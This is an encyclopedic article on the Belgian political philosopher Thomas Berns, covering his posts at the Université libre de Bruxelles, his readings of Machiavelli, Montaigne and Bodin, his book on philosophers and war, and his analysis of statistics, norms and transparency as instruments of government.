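# Thomas Berns, philosopher of norms, statistics and government at the Université libre de Bruxelles

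## Training, university posts and present role

Thomas Berns (born 1967) is a Belgian political philosopher who teaches at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), a French-speaking university in Brussels. He writes about Renaissance political thought, above all Machiavelli, and about the laws, measurements and statistics that modern societies use to steer people. Readers outside philosophy mostly know him for a 2013 article in which he and the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy gave the name "algorithmic governmentality" to a way of governing by automatically collected data and predicted behaviour. The term has since spread into other fields. His author page on Cairn.info, a portal for academic journals, lists the article as his most viewed, ahead of pieces on statistics, secrecy and insult.

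When that article appeared, Berns had been publishing for nearly twenty years, starting with work on Machiavelli's account of how Rome got its laws.

### From a thesis on Romulus to a professorship

Berns wrote his final master's thesis on Machiavelli's Romulus, under the Italian title "Il Romolo machiavelliano". Berns (1997) notes in *L'originarité du questionnement sur la loi à la Renaissance*, an essay on sixteenth-century writers who asked where law comes from, that the arts faculty of the University of Ferrara planned to publish the thesis in 1998, though this does not mean that he studied there. In the legend, Romulus kills his brother Remus and founds Rome. Christian and pagan commentators had condemned the killing, justified it by Rome's later greatness or blamed somebody else for it. Machiavelli acknowledged the crime and judged it as a political act, which caught Berns's attention.

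Berns then published several articles in quick succession. The first, Berns (1994), is a ten-page commentary on Machiavelli and the corruption of Rome, in a German journal of Romance literary history. Four more appeared in 1996, in French and Italian, three of them on Machiavelli and one, of about forty pages, on Montaigne's idea that laws have authority simply because they are laws. Another paper, on Machiavelli's own "anti-Machiavellianism", comes from a colloquium that ULB held on 9 and 10 May 1996. Dierkens (1997) published the proceedings as *L'antimachiavélisme, de la Renaissance aux Lumières*. The Ferrara essay, also from 1997, discusses Machiavelli and Montaigne alongside the historian Francesco Guicciardini and the jurist Jean Bodin.

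Berns published his first book, the 454-page *Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* ("The violence of law in the Renaissance"), with Kimé in Paris in 2000. The Dutch-language review *Thomas Berns, Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* (2003) describes it as absorbing and as built on two thinkers from the margins of the history of philosophy. Both thinkers stress diversity, whereas philosophers since Plato have mostly looked for unity and firm foundations.

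Neither ULB's profiles of Berns nor his author notes give the subject, year or supervisor of a doctorate, his earliest research posts, or the date he became a professor.

In a Spanish article on Machiavelli and evil, *De la exposición de lo político al mal en Maquiavelo*, Berns (2006) gave his address as ULB's Centre for Philosophy of Law. The University of Liege, in its course entry *Philosophy of Law* (2009), listed him as substitute lecturer for 2008–2009, with no permanent holder named. The thirty-hour course, for second-year students of philosophy and of communication, covered legal positivism (roughly, the view that law is whatever the recognised authorities have laid down) and ancient and modern theories of natural law. Its stated aim was to reflect on the danger and the inevitability of appeals to natural law. For a seminar on law and the state in the spring of that academic year,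 the University of Liege listed him as affiliated with both universities ("ULB/ULg"). By the winter of 2021 he was signing as professor of political philosophy at ULB.

### The Brussels centres

In April 2026, the Université libre de Bruxelles' profile *Thomas Berns* still listed him as "Professor" and gave his subjects as political philosophy and Renaissance philosophy. His entry in the university's research register, *BERNS Thomas*, places him in two research units.

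One is PHI, the philosophy research centre. It covers the whole discipline and its history, from logic and metaphysics to ethics and aesthetics, and its members are supposed to take up problems from outside philosophy, in art, law, politics and the sciences. Berns does this in most of his later work, which starts from something that lawyers, officials or engineers do. In April 2026 his name was second on the membership list (Université libre de Bruxelles, *PHI*), after Arnaud Pelletier's. The philosopher of science Isabelle Stengers is also on the list.

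The other unit is the Centre for Political Theory, which belongs to the Institute of Sociology and brings philosophers and political scientists together. In May 2026 the centre listed six academic staff, including Berns, on the Université libre de Bruxelles page *Corps académique*. He does not appear as a director on any of these lists.

The Centre for Political Theory is also affiliated with the Maison des Sciences Humaines ("House of the Human Sciences"), an umbrella body that ULB research centres can join. The Maison hosts the profile that gives Berns's rank and subjects. This affiliation is in addition to his place in the faculty, and there is no sign that he holds a separate post at the Maison.

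His link with the Perelman Centre for Philosophy of Law, whose address he used in 2006, is older and of a different kind. According to the university's *Perelman Center for legal philosophy*, Henri Buch, Paul Foriers and Chaïm Perelman founded the centre in 1967, and it joined the Faculty of Law in 1982. Perelman was a philosopher of argument whose "new rhetoric" dealt with the reasons people give one another when strict proof is impossible, as in court. The "School of Brussels" grew out of combining that theory with close observation of what lawyers and judges do.

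### Teaching and editing

Berns's closest colleague on the legal side is Julie Allard, who also worked at the Centre for Philosophy of Law, in 2003 and 2004. Her curriculum vitae (2018) lists her as a professor in ULB's Faculty of Law since October 2014. The University of Liège's course catalogue entry *Seminar on legal and political philosophy, and Perelman Chair II* (2023) names the two as the lecturers for 2023–2024. The course has 24 hours of lectures and 12 of seminar and is part of an advanced master's programme in philosophy and political theories. The Perelman Chair lets ULB invite well-known foreign professors each year.

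Berns and Allard had already edited a book together, *Pensées du droit, lois de la philosophie* (2012), a collection of essays in honour of Guy Haarscher, who was retiring from ULB. Haarscher had written his doctoral thesis on Marx under Perelman, took over the Centre for Philosophy of Law after Perelman's death and presided over it until 2011. He was known for his work on human rights, secularism and free speech. In their preface, the editors credit him with treating court judgments as philosophical material in their own right. They also ask whether "philosophy of law" means philosophers examining law from outside, as they might examine art or science, or a philosophy that grows within the legal world and takes lawyers' own concerns seriously. They see a risk of idealism when philosophers who want foundations meet jurists who want rules, and they recommend attention to actual cases as the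 protection against it. In his own chapter, Berns takes the second approach to philosophy of law and looks for a morality internal to legal practice, which he reduces to an art of making connections.

His other collective volumes range more widely. He edited *Le droit saisi par le collectif* (roughly, "law in the grip of the collective") in 2004. With Déborah Brosteaux, a colleague at PHI, he edited *Traces de guerre* ("Traces of war"), which Ninon Grangé reviewed in 2023. A volume with P. Sebastianelli and A. Arienzo on contemporary norms, resistance and "post-sovereign" perspectives is dated 30 December 2025. He has also continued his Renaissance work, with a chapter in *Machiavelli Then and Now* from Cambridge University Press (Berns, 2022).

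### The hunger strike of 2021

Berns co-wrote *Récit d'une grève de la faim* (Hetmanska, Deleixhe and Berns, 2021), an account in the journal *Multitudes* of a hunger strike that took place partly on his own campus. About 470 undocumented migrants began the strike on 24 May 2021 at three sites in Brussels: the Béguinage church, ULB and its Dutch-speaking sister university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Nina Hetmanska was then a doctoral student at the Perelman Centre, and Martin Deleixhe belongs to the Centre for Political Theory. They and Berns write from the strikers' side, and Hetmanska sat on ULB's support committee for undocumented migrants.

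The strikers had lived and worked in Belgium for years. Months of occupations, weekly marches and lobbying had got them nowhere. They chose the campuses because police may not enter without the university's consent, and because both universities had made public statements of hospitality that an eviction would have contradicted. At first they asked for clear, permanent criteria for legal residence and an independent commission to apply them. Over the sixty days of the strike, they narrowed their demand to collective residence rights for their own group. The socialist and green parties then threatened to leave the federal government if anyone died.

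The strike ended with a compromise that lawyers and associations negotiated with the state secretary for asylum, Sammy Mahdi, and that was presented to the strikers as settled. The authorities would treat each file separately, within a broader and more favourable frame of reference, but they gave no legal guarantee. Hetmanska and colleagues acknowledge that the terms were weak because the strikers' own supporters, frightened by the strikers' physical decline, wanted a way out as badly as the government did. In a postscript written three months later, they report the first individual decisions and quote from one that went against a long-resident former striker.

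A smaller episode during the strike is the philosophically interesting one. Mahdi opened a "neutral zone", an office where strikers could learn about existing legal procedures, the same ones under which many of them had already been refused several times. The strikers took the offer as an insult and stayed away, and Mahdi had to close the office within days. The three authors call it a simulacrum of law, because the strikers wanted to argue about the rules and were offered only information about them. This legal and political complaint fits closely with what Berns had been writing about since the 1990s, the place of conflict in the making of law.

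### Main books

In a review of *La guerre des philosophes* (2019), Fabris (2021) reads the book as a natural sequel to those of 2000, 2005 and 2009, and so treats Berns's historical and contemporary work as one project. The dates support this reading at least in part, since the book on statistics falls in the middle of the sequence.

- 2000, *Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* (Kimé): Machiavelli and Montaigne on the origin of law.
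- 2005, *Souveraineté, droit et gouvernementalité* (Léo Scheer): readings of modern politics that start from Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century theorist of sovereignty.
- 2009, *Gouverner sans gouverner* ("Governing without governing", PUF): a history of statistics as a political instrument.
- 2010, *Du courage* (Les Belles Lettres): a philosophical history of courage.
- 2019, *La guerre des philosophes* ("The philosophers' war", PUF): how philosophers from Plato onwards have written about war.
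- 2021, *Éthique de la communication et de l'information*, by Berns and Tyler Reigeluth (Éditions de l'Université de Bruxelles): an introduction to the ethics of communication in an age of advanced technology.

### Governmentality and norm

Berns took the word "governmentality" in the title of his 2005 book from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who developed the idea in his lectures at the Collège de France in the late 1970s. Foucault returned to an older, wider sense of "government", which until the eighteenth century could also mean running a household, bringing up children, guiding souls or controlling oneself. He used "governmentality" for ways of steering people's conduct through knowledge and arrangements, rather than by command alone. Those who govern in this way act on a population, with its habits and regularities, and have to study it first.

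When cars go too fast past a school, the town council can set a limit and fine offenders, which is command. It can also count the cars, find out at what hours they speed, narrow the road there and put up a display that shows each driver's speed. Most drivers then slow down voluntarily, and many start to check their speedometers, though the limit may still be in force. Foucault claimed that over several centuries in the West the second way of governing had come to prevail over older forms of power, but he did not think that law had disappeared.

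The second idea is the norm. ULB describes Berns in its profile as a philosopher of politics, laws and "norms in the broad sense". A norm here is any standard that guides or measures conduct, including laws, averages, school rankings, the technical standard for a plug and the profile a shop uses to predict what a customer will buy next.

Parents of a small child meet two kinds of norm. The law that requires a car seat is a legal norm, because a public authority laid it down and the parents can read it, contest a fine in court or break it. The growth chart at the clinic is a different kind. A nurse uses it to tell the parents that their daughter weighs less than nine in ten children her age. Statisticians drew the curve from the measurements of many other children. No parliament voted on it and it contains no order, but the parents go home and change what she eats.

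## Law, conflict and war in the historical books

In his 1997 essay on the origin of law, and at much greater length in *Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* (2000), Berns asks why a law binds anyone. Political philosophers have mostly given one of two answers. The older is that a law binds because it agrees with something above politics, such as God's will or the order of nature. The modern one is that it binds because free individuals consented to it by contract. Berns objects that both answers explain law by something that came before it, and so never examine the obligation itself. Most modern readers will accept this objection to God and nature, since contract theorists made it themselves. But contract theory also assumes a self-governing individual without explaining how such an individual comes to exist. This assumption has a political drawback, because if people are free first and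 subject to law afterwards, law can only limit their freedom, and freedom means no more than being left alone.

Berns looks for another answer in the sixteenth century, just before the idea of the contract revived. He thinks the writers of that time had a positive doctrine of their own, whereas historians of philosophy usually say that they undermined the belief in a natural order and so prepared the way for the contract. He asks whether anyone has described the origin of law without tacitly assuming something earlier. He does not mean a date or a first state by "origin", and he even denies that politics had a birth.

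The historians J. G. A. Pocock, in *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975), and Quentin Skinner had already turned to Machiavelli for a way out of a similar choice. They recovered a republican tradition that runs from the Italian cities through the English republicans to the American and French revolutions, and set it against both liberals, who start from the individual, and communitarians, who start from the community and its shared values. Berns joins them, with reservations. He thinks republicans neglect law because they associate it with liberalism, and he wants to put it back at the centre. He also finds them so occupied with how a political language passed from one writer to the next that they sometimes forget to ask what justifies it. And where they see the Renaissance tradition ending, with Guicciardini, Bodin and Montaigne, he sees people who took up Machiavelli's question and answered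 it differently. This last disagreement matters most for his case, because if Machiavelli and Montaigne can contradict each other without either appealing to nature or a contract, a real debate is possible outside the usual two answers.

### Rome's quarrels and Rome's laws

Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy* contrasts Sparta, which got its constitution all at once from a wise lawgiver, Lycurgus, with Rome, whose constitution developed piecemeal through centuries of quarrels between the common people and the nobles. One such quarrel led to the creation of the tribunes, who protected the people. Few of his contemporaries saw any good in discord, but Machiavelli concluded that all laws in favour of liberty arise from this disunion.

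Machiavelli thought that people do good only when they have to, and that they will not accept a new institution until a danger to the city makes them see that they need it. As Berns explains, a serious conflict is such a danger. It can lead to a good law because it forces people who agree on little else to agree that something must change. But it may also ruin the city before the new law is made.

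Conflict often ends badly. In Florence it hardened into parties that served only their leaders. In Rome, the struggle over the Agrarian Law, which concerned the distribution of land, had every feature of the fruitful quarrels and still ended in bloodshed. Since conflict alone cannot explain why some quarrels were fruitful, Machiavelli adds that good laws must already have formed the people who quarrel. Rome's examples of virtue came from good education, and good education came from good laws. These laws in turn came from the tumults that so many people condemned.

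This is a circle, and Berns thinks Machiavelli needed it. Critics of Rome could argue that if only disorder came before the laws, Rome owed its greatness to luck, and that if there was some earlier order, somebody must have made it, which brings back the wise lawgiver. The circle avoids both conclusions, but it also means that law never settles conflict for good. Berns finds Machiavelli's real originality here, more than in the claim that order comes out of disorder.

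But no city could enter such a circle from outside. Machiavelli judged Naples and Milan too unequal for laws to restrain their corruption. He also saw no gradual, legal path to freedom for states that began in servitude, so on these terms he had nothing to offer Florence, his own city.

### What excuses Romulus

In the colloquium paper that Dierkens published, Berns goes through the chapter of Machiavelli's *Discourses* on the killing of Remus. Machiavelli holds that a founder must act alone because a crowd has too many opinions to agree on a constitution. Romulus solves the problem of the beginning, though not comfortably, by killing his brother and then immediately setting up a Senate. Machiavelli concludes that if the deed accuses Romulus, the effect should excuse him.

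Berns spends much of the paper arguing that this is different from "the end justifies the means", although it sounds similar. The effect that excuses Romulus is the Senate. It was a republican body, but Berns cares more that it later became one of the two sides in the quarrels that gave Rome its laws. Romulus took sole power and used it to create something whose future he could not control. His deed was a crime that no law could have authorised. If good laws grow only out of conflicts that laws have already shaped, somebody has to impose law once, from outside, for the process to start.

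When Romulus killed his brother, nobody could know how the murder would turn out. Berns therefore argues that one cannot say Romulus had the right to kill him, only that he *will have had* it, once the effect has appeared. Caesar also made himself sole master of Rome, but Machiavelli condemned him to eternal infamy. The cynical prince of popular "Machiavellism" knows his purpose in advance and uses it to excuse anything, whereas Romulus could not be sure he would succeed.

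This does clear Machiavelli of the cruder charge, but it is little help to anyone judging a founder at the time, since Romulus and Caesar look much alike until the results are known. Berns accepts this and even regards the uncertainty as the best protection against Machiavellism, because a ruler who cannot know that he will be excused cannot claim the excuse beforehand. It is unclear whether that would restrain an ambitious man.

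Berns also deliberately leaves a contradiction in Machiavelli unresolved. Rome needs no founder in the story of the quarrels, but in the story of Romulus the founder does everything. Other scholars have tried to reconcile the two stories by bringing in outside historical facts, as if Machiavelli were talking about different things. Berns says that each story both needs and excludes the other, and that law therefore has no single beginning.

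The tension remains after the city is founded. Machiavelli wrote that a republic must often return to its beginning if it is to last. This return revives the fear and force of the founding, since there is no original constitution to recover. His example is Lucius Brutus, who pretended to be mad while he lived close to Rome's last king, then helped bring down the monarchy. Brutus later revived the law by going so far as to condemn his own sons to death and watch their execution.

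### Montaigne and the source of the river

Francesco Guicciardini, who knew and criticised Machiavelli, agreed with him about the violence. He wrote that a state is nothing but violence over its subjects, in some cases under a respectable title. But he could not accept that discord did any good, so he could not derive law from violence. His discussion of how Florence should keep Pisa ends in force and cruelty.

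Montaigne also finds nothing respectable in the origin of laws. He says in the *Essays* that laws keep their credit because they are laws, not because they are just, and that this is the only foundation of their authority, a "mystical foundation". Berns distinguishes two of Montaigne's criticisms that lead up to this phrase. The first is that laws come from poor sources, since their makers are often fools and always vain and irresolute men. Montaigne once traced a widely respected custom back to its source and found its foundation so weak that it nearly disgusted him. The second is that laws do not fit particular cases. Even if legislators picked out a hundred thousand situations and attached a law to each, the next event would still differ from all of them. Montaigne sees no help in natural law either, as its defenders cannot agree whether there are three such laws or four.

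Montaigne wants people to keep the laws they have, because any replacement would have an equally poor origin. He also lived through the French wars of religion, and a search for the origins of laws gives every faction an argument. He compares laws to rivers, which start as a trickle and gain in size and dignity as they flow. So a law has authority when nobody remembers its origin, and people obey it by repeating it. For example, few people could say who decided that a will needs two witnesses, or why two, but a court will still reject a will that has one.

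Machiavelli and Montaigne both deny that law has a rational foundation, but they give opposite advice. Machiavelli thinks citizens keep the law alive by returning to its origins, whereas Montaigne thinks this would destroy its authority. Berns also sees a political difference between them. In Machiavelli, people are always already involved in making law, while Montaigne sketches a theory of sovereignty guaranteed only by history. Montaigne's position is somewhat awkward, since he published the secret he thought people should forget.

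Daniel Acke reviewed Berns's 2000 book for a Dutch journal of legal philosophy. In *Thomas Berns, Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* he praises its wealth of material, which includes the successive interpretations of Romulus's crime and a comparison of Montaigne with the humanist lawyers of his time. He also notes that Berns wants to use this material today to show that law can move citizens to act as well as protect them from coercion. He has reservations about the book's premises, method and style. He recognises the influence of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who had lectured on Montaigne's "mystical foundation", in the claim that one can never grasp the origin of law directly. Berns speaks of an "aporetic method" (one that works through dead ends) and even of a "non-method", and says halfway through that his findings resist any synthesis. Acke finds that the reasoning keeps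 doubling and branching without a clear conclusion, and that the sentences are just as convoluted.

The complaint concerns Berns's argument as well as his style. If every attempt to define the origin of law destroys that origin, a critic will have trouble showing that he is wrong about it. The shorter 1997 essay is less open to this objection because its claims about each author appear beside the passages meant to support them.

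### Bodin's sovereign

Berns began his argument about Bodin's *Six Books of the Republic* (1576) in two shorter pieces, before *Souveraineté, droit et gouvernementalité* (2005). In the 1997 essay, he points out that Bodin gives two incompatible accounts of the state's origin. In one, the state grows out of the family, and the sovereign rules as a father rules his children, under an order God set up. In the other, families fought, the winners enslaved the losers, and the words "prince" and "subject" came into use only afterwards.

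Berns thinks Bodin needs the violent origin for his idea of sovereignty, and he has a good piece of evidence. Bodin says sovereignty must be perpetual, so a man who holds power for a fixed term is only looking after it for someone else. But if he refuses by force to give it back, Bodin calls him both a tyrant and a sovereign in the same sentence, much as a robber possesses what he has stolen. Elsewhere Bodin firmly separates tyrants from kings, but Berns replies that this distinction concerns how a ruler governs, not who is sovereign.

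Berns took the matter further in a paper for a 2001 colloquium at Tours. Lombart (2016) summarises the paper in *Droit et justice dans l'Europe de la Renaissance*. Berns argues that law and sovereignty do not naturally belong together, since the sovereign is first of all someone who can set the law aside. Bodin joins them by making the sovereign the one who makes law. Because Bodin then refuses to divide sovereignty, he rejects the mixed constitution, which Machiavelli thought Rome had gained from its quarrels, and leaves history and its disorders out of his theory.

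A sovereign of this kind still has to manage his subjects, and Bodin proposes new ways to do it. Abolishing the communities that stand between subject and ruler leads toward tyranny, but strengthening them invites subversion, so the ruler should keep them and disperse them. He should also gather information about his people through a census. The paper moves from sovereignty through law to something close to Foucault's governmentality, following the order of the 2005 title.

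Berns wrote *Du courage* (2010) with Laurence Blésin and Gaëlle Jeanmart. He had already discussed courage in his reading of Machiavelli, for whom laws stay weak until a citizen has the courage to enforce them against powerful people who break them.

### How philosophers keep war at a distance

In *La guerre des philosophes* (2019), Berns turns from conflict inside the city to war outside it. According to *Penser la guerre* (2019), a leaflet from the publisher Puf, he argues that war obsesses philosophers but that they can deal with it only by neutralising it.

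Fabris describes the three ways of doing this that Berns finds repeatedly from Plato onwards. Some philosophers generalise war by treating all reality as strife, so that war becomes one more instance and its armies, ranks and victims fade from view. Others use analogy, comparing war to the soul's struggle against the body, or states to individuals quarrelling in a state of nature. Others exaggerate it into a total war that no order could contain. This exaggeration is politically useful because a city can justify its own order by the chaos it claims to shut out.

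Berns also studies these habits of thought in law and trade. Medieval writers asked whether a war was just and whether those who fought it had the right intention. Modern jurists increasingly treated war as a relation between equal sovereign states and regulated how those states fought. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on the law of nations, dreamed of a war in which civilians would go on trading and living more or less in peace. Others, including Montesquieu, hoped that commerce alone would overcome conflict.

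Much of the book's force comes from its treatment of people whom the rules of this tamed war did not protect. Colonised peoples, Saracens and pirates remained permanent enemies, and Europe's rules went together with a space outside Europe where they did not apply. Inside the city, philosophers moved the subordination of women and slaves into the household, where it no longer looked political. Historians such as Herodotus, Thucydides and Livy show more of this.

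Machiavelli is the main exception among the philosophers. He wanted citizens to bear arms, which brings war into the city, and he traced a republic's freedom to its internal conflicts and its power abroad. This is the 1997 argument on a larger scale.

Fabris is a sympathetic reader and mainly suggests additions, such as the Roman poet Lucretius. A more serious objection is that the charge of evasion may be too easy to prove. Philosophers also generalise, compare and exaggerate when they write about love or money, and if all of this counts as evasion, they can do little without evading their subject. Berns's case is stronger when he can show what effect the evasion had, as with Vattel's peaceful civilians and the colonies where no such peace was available.

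### Looking back at Sodom

*Traces de guerre*, the collective volume that Berns edited with Déborah Brosteaux, studies war through what it leaves behind in peacetime. The contributors write about subjects including the film *Shoah*, rebuilt German cities and a video of the dead at Izbica in Kosovo. Mellenthin (2023), in *Traces de guerre*, counts nine contributions and thinks the main question of what is special about war when one looks at it through its traces remains open.

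Berns's own subject is Lot's wife. In *Traces*, an interview with both editors in L'art même, he explains what struck him in the biblical story. She has to leave her home, looks back once at the burning city and becomes a pillar of salt, and the story doesn't even name her. Abraham is allowed to look at the same destruction because he accepts it as part of a larger plan. In the 1990s, Berns had admired Machiavelli for refusing to excuse Remus's death as part of a divine plan for Rome. He rejects the same kind of excuse here, but now he sides with the person who has lost everything.

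The editors do not quite agree about what to do with such traces. Berns wants to stay as close as possible to the material thing and speaks of "an art of not interpreting". Brosteaux defends memory, including its later rewriting. She also doubts that a photograph of ruins avoids making war beautiful just because it shows only a trace. She says one way to resist beautifying war is to supply the context: whose house it was, which army destroyed it and when, and which company made the weapons.

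## How statistics became a way of governing

Berns built *Gouverner sans gouverner* (2009) around the chapter of a very long work in which Bodin recommends a census. *Govern by numbers to rule better*, Ouishare's interview with Berns, explains the book's two theses. The first is that the political and moral ideal of transparency grew out of proposals for censuses at the end of the Renaissance. The second rests on a distinction between governing reality, which means having a plan and imposing it, and governing *from* reality, which means recording what people already do and using the record as a guide. Berns thinks that people who govern from the record appear to hold back, and govern far more as a result.

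A minister of education who orders schools to teach more mathematics has to defend the order. If she instead publishes a table of schools by their mathematics results, many headteachers will add lessons even though she hasn't ordered anything. The title "Governing without governing" refers to this apparent restraint. In *Rendre la révolte impossible* ("Making revolt impossible"), Berns (2013) warns against taking it to mean that nobody governs. He says there has never been so much governing, and that it is strong because it seems to stick to the facts.

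The subtitle describes the work as a "political archaeology of statistics", using Foucault's word for research into the assumptions that people needed before they could think in a certain way. Historians often trace government by numbers to the seventeenth century and to John Graunt, who studied London's death records and hoped that arithmetic would support an "honest harmless policy". Berns starts almost a century earlier, before statistics had techniques of its own, and asks why people thought it good to count a whole population. He thinks the count had a moral purpose, which required the subjects to take part. In his view, this is missing from the usual explanation that princes wanted a firmer hold on their land and on passive subjects.

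### The return of the censor

In ancient Rome, magistrates called censors registered citizens and their property every five years and watched over their morals. Machiavelli had admired them for slowing the corruption of the republic. From the 1570s, several writers wanted to bring the censors back. Berns goes through their texts one by one in *Poverty, and the Idea of “Census” at the End of the Renaissance*.

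Berns first distinguishes governing by statistics from keeping a ruler's secret register. A French collection of political maxims from 1576 praises the emperor Augustus for recording Rome's soldiers, ships, provinces and revenues in his own hand. At the end of the century, the Italian writer Scipione Ammirato compared such a register to the "secret book" that a great merchant keeps away from his clerks. It lists what the prince owns, with a view to war. Since his subjects never see it, it does little to change how they live. Another maxim in the French collection describes something closer to a census, which lists every town, farm and fief, and all the inhabitants, whatever their age or rank, with their goods. The collection's anonymous author adds that the Roman practice is easy to imitate.

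Bodin made the first structured case for a census. He wanted censors to record people's names, ages, rank, trade, livelihood and property. The state could then tax everyone according to their wealth, which would answer the "just complaints" of poor people whom the rich had loaded with taxes while exempting themselves. It would also know how many people it could call on for elections, war, public duties and colonies. The register of names and ages would prevent "a million lawsuits". Officials could recognise vagabonds, idlers and thieves wherever they went, and drive them out.

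Besides this administrative work, Bodin's censor has a moral task. He makes people tremble and blush with "a look, a word", but has no jurisdiction and passes no judgment. Bodin thought this necessary because the worst vices, such as perjury, drunkenness and gambling, never come to court. He also wanted the censors to look after the education of the young, since laws are useless to people who have been badly brought up. The censor's influence is continuous, whereas a judge acts only after an offence. Berns's main point is that counting people and influencing their morals are the same act. A man who has to declare his trade and income must look at his own life as the censor would, and may start to correct it before anyone tells him to.

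Bodin knew the objections to a census. It would expose the private household and mix its affairs with those of the city, which Aristotle had kept apart. The Bible also seemed to forbid it, since the Second Book of Samuel treats King David's count of his people as a sin. Bodin replied that only cheats and tricksters object to having others know how they live, while good people, "who do not fear the light", will always be pleased to have their rank, goods and way of life known. This reply makes anyone who raises the privacy objection look suspicious, but doesn't really answer it.

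Three later writers took up the idea of the censor with different aims. Justus Lipsius, a humanist from the Low Countries, wanted a register of property so that taxes would be equal, and imagined everyone's fortune, rank, age and occupation laid out "as in a picture". He then discussed luxury in money, buildings, banquets and clothes, and advised the prince to submit to the censor himself and to correct his people slowly. Johannes Althusius, a German Calvinist jurist, gave the office to the church elders and kept only its moral role. Antoine de Montchrétien, in a treatise on political economy from 1615, wanted all subjects to declare their income, even if this exposed "the secret of houses". He hoped to separate the "true poor", who deserved charity, from beggars whom charity only made lazy and whom the state should expel. Berns observes that poverty becomes an object of science here for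 a moral reason.

These texts support the historical thesis unevenly. By Berns's own account, Lipsius did not understand that the count itself can discipline people, and Althusius added nothing about counting. The support therefore comes from Bodin and from Montchrétien, who borrowed from him. According to *Censure, vérité et raison d’État en Italie*, some Italian theorists of reason of state accepted Bodin's model of a Roman-style censor, but the leading Catholic ones rejected or ignored it in favour of censorship by the Church. All of these texts are proposals, so they are good evidence of how people justified counting but much weaker evidence of what a census did to the people in it.

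### How a count becomes a norm

Berns extends the argument to the present in *Gouverner sans fin, ou quand le réel nous gouverne* ("Governing without end, or when reality governs us"), the conclusion to a collective volume. He plays on two meanings of *fin*, since this kind of government has no stopping point or declared purpose. He finds it in technical standards, which define what a thing is; in reports, in which people describe their own activities; and in statistics that seem to draw norms from the data.

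The mechanism is clearest in reporting, which Berns mentions research centres, among other bodies, have to do. Suppose a ministry asks every centre to state each year how many articles its members published and how much outside money they raised. The centres do the counting themselves, and their figures are correct. The ministry then ranks the centres by these figures, and the ranking seems to be only a record of what each centre did. The director of a centre near the bottom advises her colleagues to write short articles and leave their books for later. Nobody ordered her to do this, and if she complains, the ministry can reply that it merely published her own figures.

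Berns and the philosopher Gaëlle Jeanmart, his co-author on *Du courage*, have compared such reports to confession. A penitent has to examine his conscience before he can tell the priest anything, and by then he may already have resolved to change. In the same way, much of a report's effect comes while the staff are filling in the form. The evaluation and ranking come later and depend on what the staff have said about themselves.

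Standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work through definitions. A European directive of 1998 describes a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has approved and that nobody has to follow. Berns quotes the European Commission's approving remark that most goods and services are subject to standards without people realising it, and that they keep things in order like "invisible forces". He objects that people who don't notice a norm cannot argue about it or see that somebody decided on it.

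Berns says it matters little whether such norms are objective, because their power comes from the claim that they are. But he sees a difficulty in that anyone can produce a standard or a ranking, so the norms compete in a market, or even a war, between ways of describing the same thing. He jokes that this is Hobbes's state of nature with norms fighting in place of people. An "effective" norm is then one that everybody converges on, whatever good or harm it does. This competition should also make the norms less convincing. A university that comes tenth in one ranking and sixtieth in another has good reason to doubt that either is simply a description of it.

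### Norms that nobody can disobey

In *Rendre la révolte impossible*, Berns compares these norms with law and points out that people can break a law, a feature so obvious that it is often forgotten. Legislators plan for this. They debate a law in an assembly, publish it before it applies, attach a penalty to it and give the accused a trial, where the argument about its meaning continues. Berns borrows here from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight principles, including publicity, clarity and stability, as the "internal morality" of law. Berns thinks that Foucault, who described law mainly as a power that forbids, missed that a person who breaks a law can force a court to discuss it.

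When a norm follows people's behaviour, its designers revise it whenever somebody departs from it, so the departure only improves the norm. Berns suggests as a slogan that we should discipline the norms and leave individuals alone. But a person who wanted to escape such a norm would have to reject a description of herself, so he says that resistance begins to look "schizophrenic". He recommends that people look after their "heterotopias", Foucault's word for real places that run by different rules from their surroundings, but he doesn't name any.

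This argument is strongest for automated systems that adjust to each user, which Berns was studying with Rouvroy at the time. It is weaker for his example of the research centre, whose director can read the ministry's criteria, attack them at a meeting or refuse to send in the form. That may cost her centre money, but people who break laws also face penalties.

Berns also concedes that he has left out the commercial, political and security interests behind the norms. He thought it more urgent to examine the norms themselves, and he thinks it isn't enough to expose hidden interests, as Marxist critics do, or to ask whether people gave informed consent, as liberal critics do. This is a large omission in an article about revolt, because people have somebody to revolt against once they know who chose the criteria and who gains from them.

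### Transparency and publicity

In *Le reste de la transparence* (2018), Berns and Salomé Frémineur quote a modern counterpart to Bodin's remark about good people and the light. Asked on television about private data, Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, answered that if you want nobody to know about something, perhaps you shouldn't be doing it. Berns had already found the same morality in the census proposals, and he and Frémineur use it to distinguish transparency from the older principle of publicity.

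Publicity concerns particular acts. A parliament debates in public and a court gives its reasons openly, so that people can challenge what these institutions have done. Publicity also has a limit, because the state may not watch the private lives of the citizens who watch it. Transparency, as Berns and Frémineur use the word, is a demand for the continuous visibility of reality and has no such limit. Publicity is supposed to restrain those who dominate others, and it gives people more room to argue about a decision. Those who call for transparency rely on the goodwill and common sense of the people being observed, and the decision itself tends to disappear. The norm disappears too, because a good standard goes unnoticed, whereas a law has to be public.

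Suppose a health minister wants to close a maternity ward. If she has to publish her reasons, her opponents know what to attack. If she instead published every ward's births, costs and complications each week, patients and doctors would gradually leave the wards with poor figures, and one might eventually close without anybody having decided to close it.

The two authors call these contrasts "quasi-axiomatic" and don't argue for them at length. They also give "transparency" a narrower meaning than usual. A journalist who demands transparency about ministers' expenses, for example, is asking for what the two authors call "publicity". The distinction still helps to sort such demands.

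### Can citizens use the numbers too?

An early review of the 2009 book, Pieret (2011), *Compte rendu du livre de Thomas Berns : Gouverner sans gouverner*, appeared in the *International Journal for the Semiotics of Law*. The most obvious objection to the book is that people without power also need statistics. A trade union can hardly show that wages have fallen behind prices if nobody has measured prices. The best source for this objection is Alain Desrosières, a statistician at INSEE, the French national statistics office, who became a leading sociologist of his own profession.

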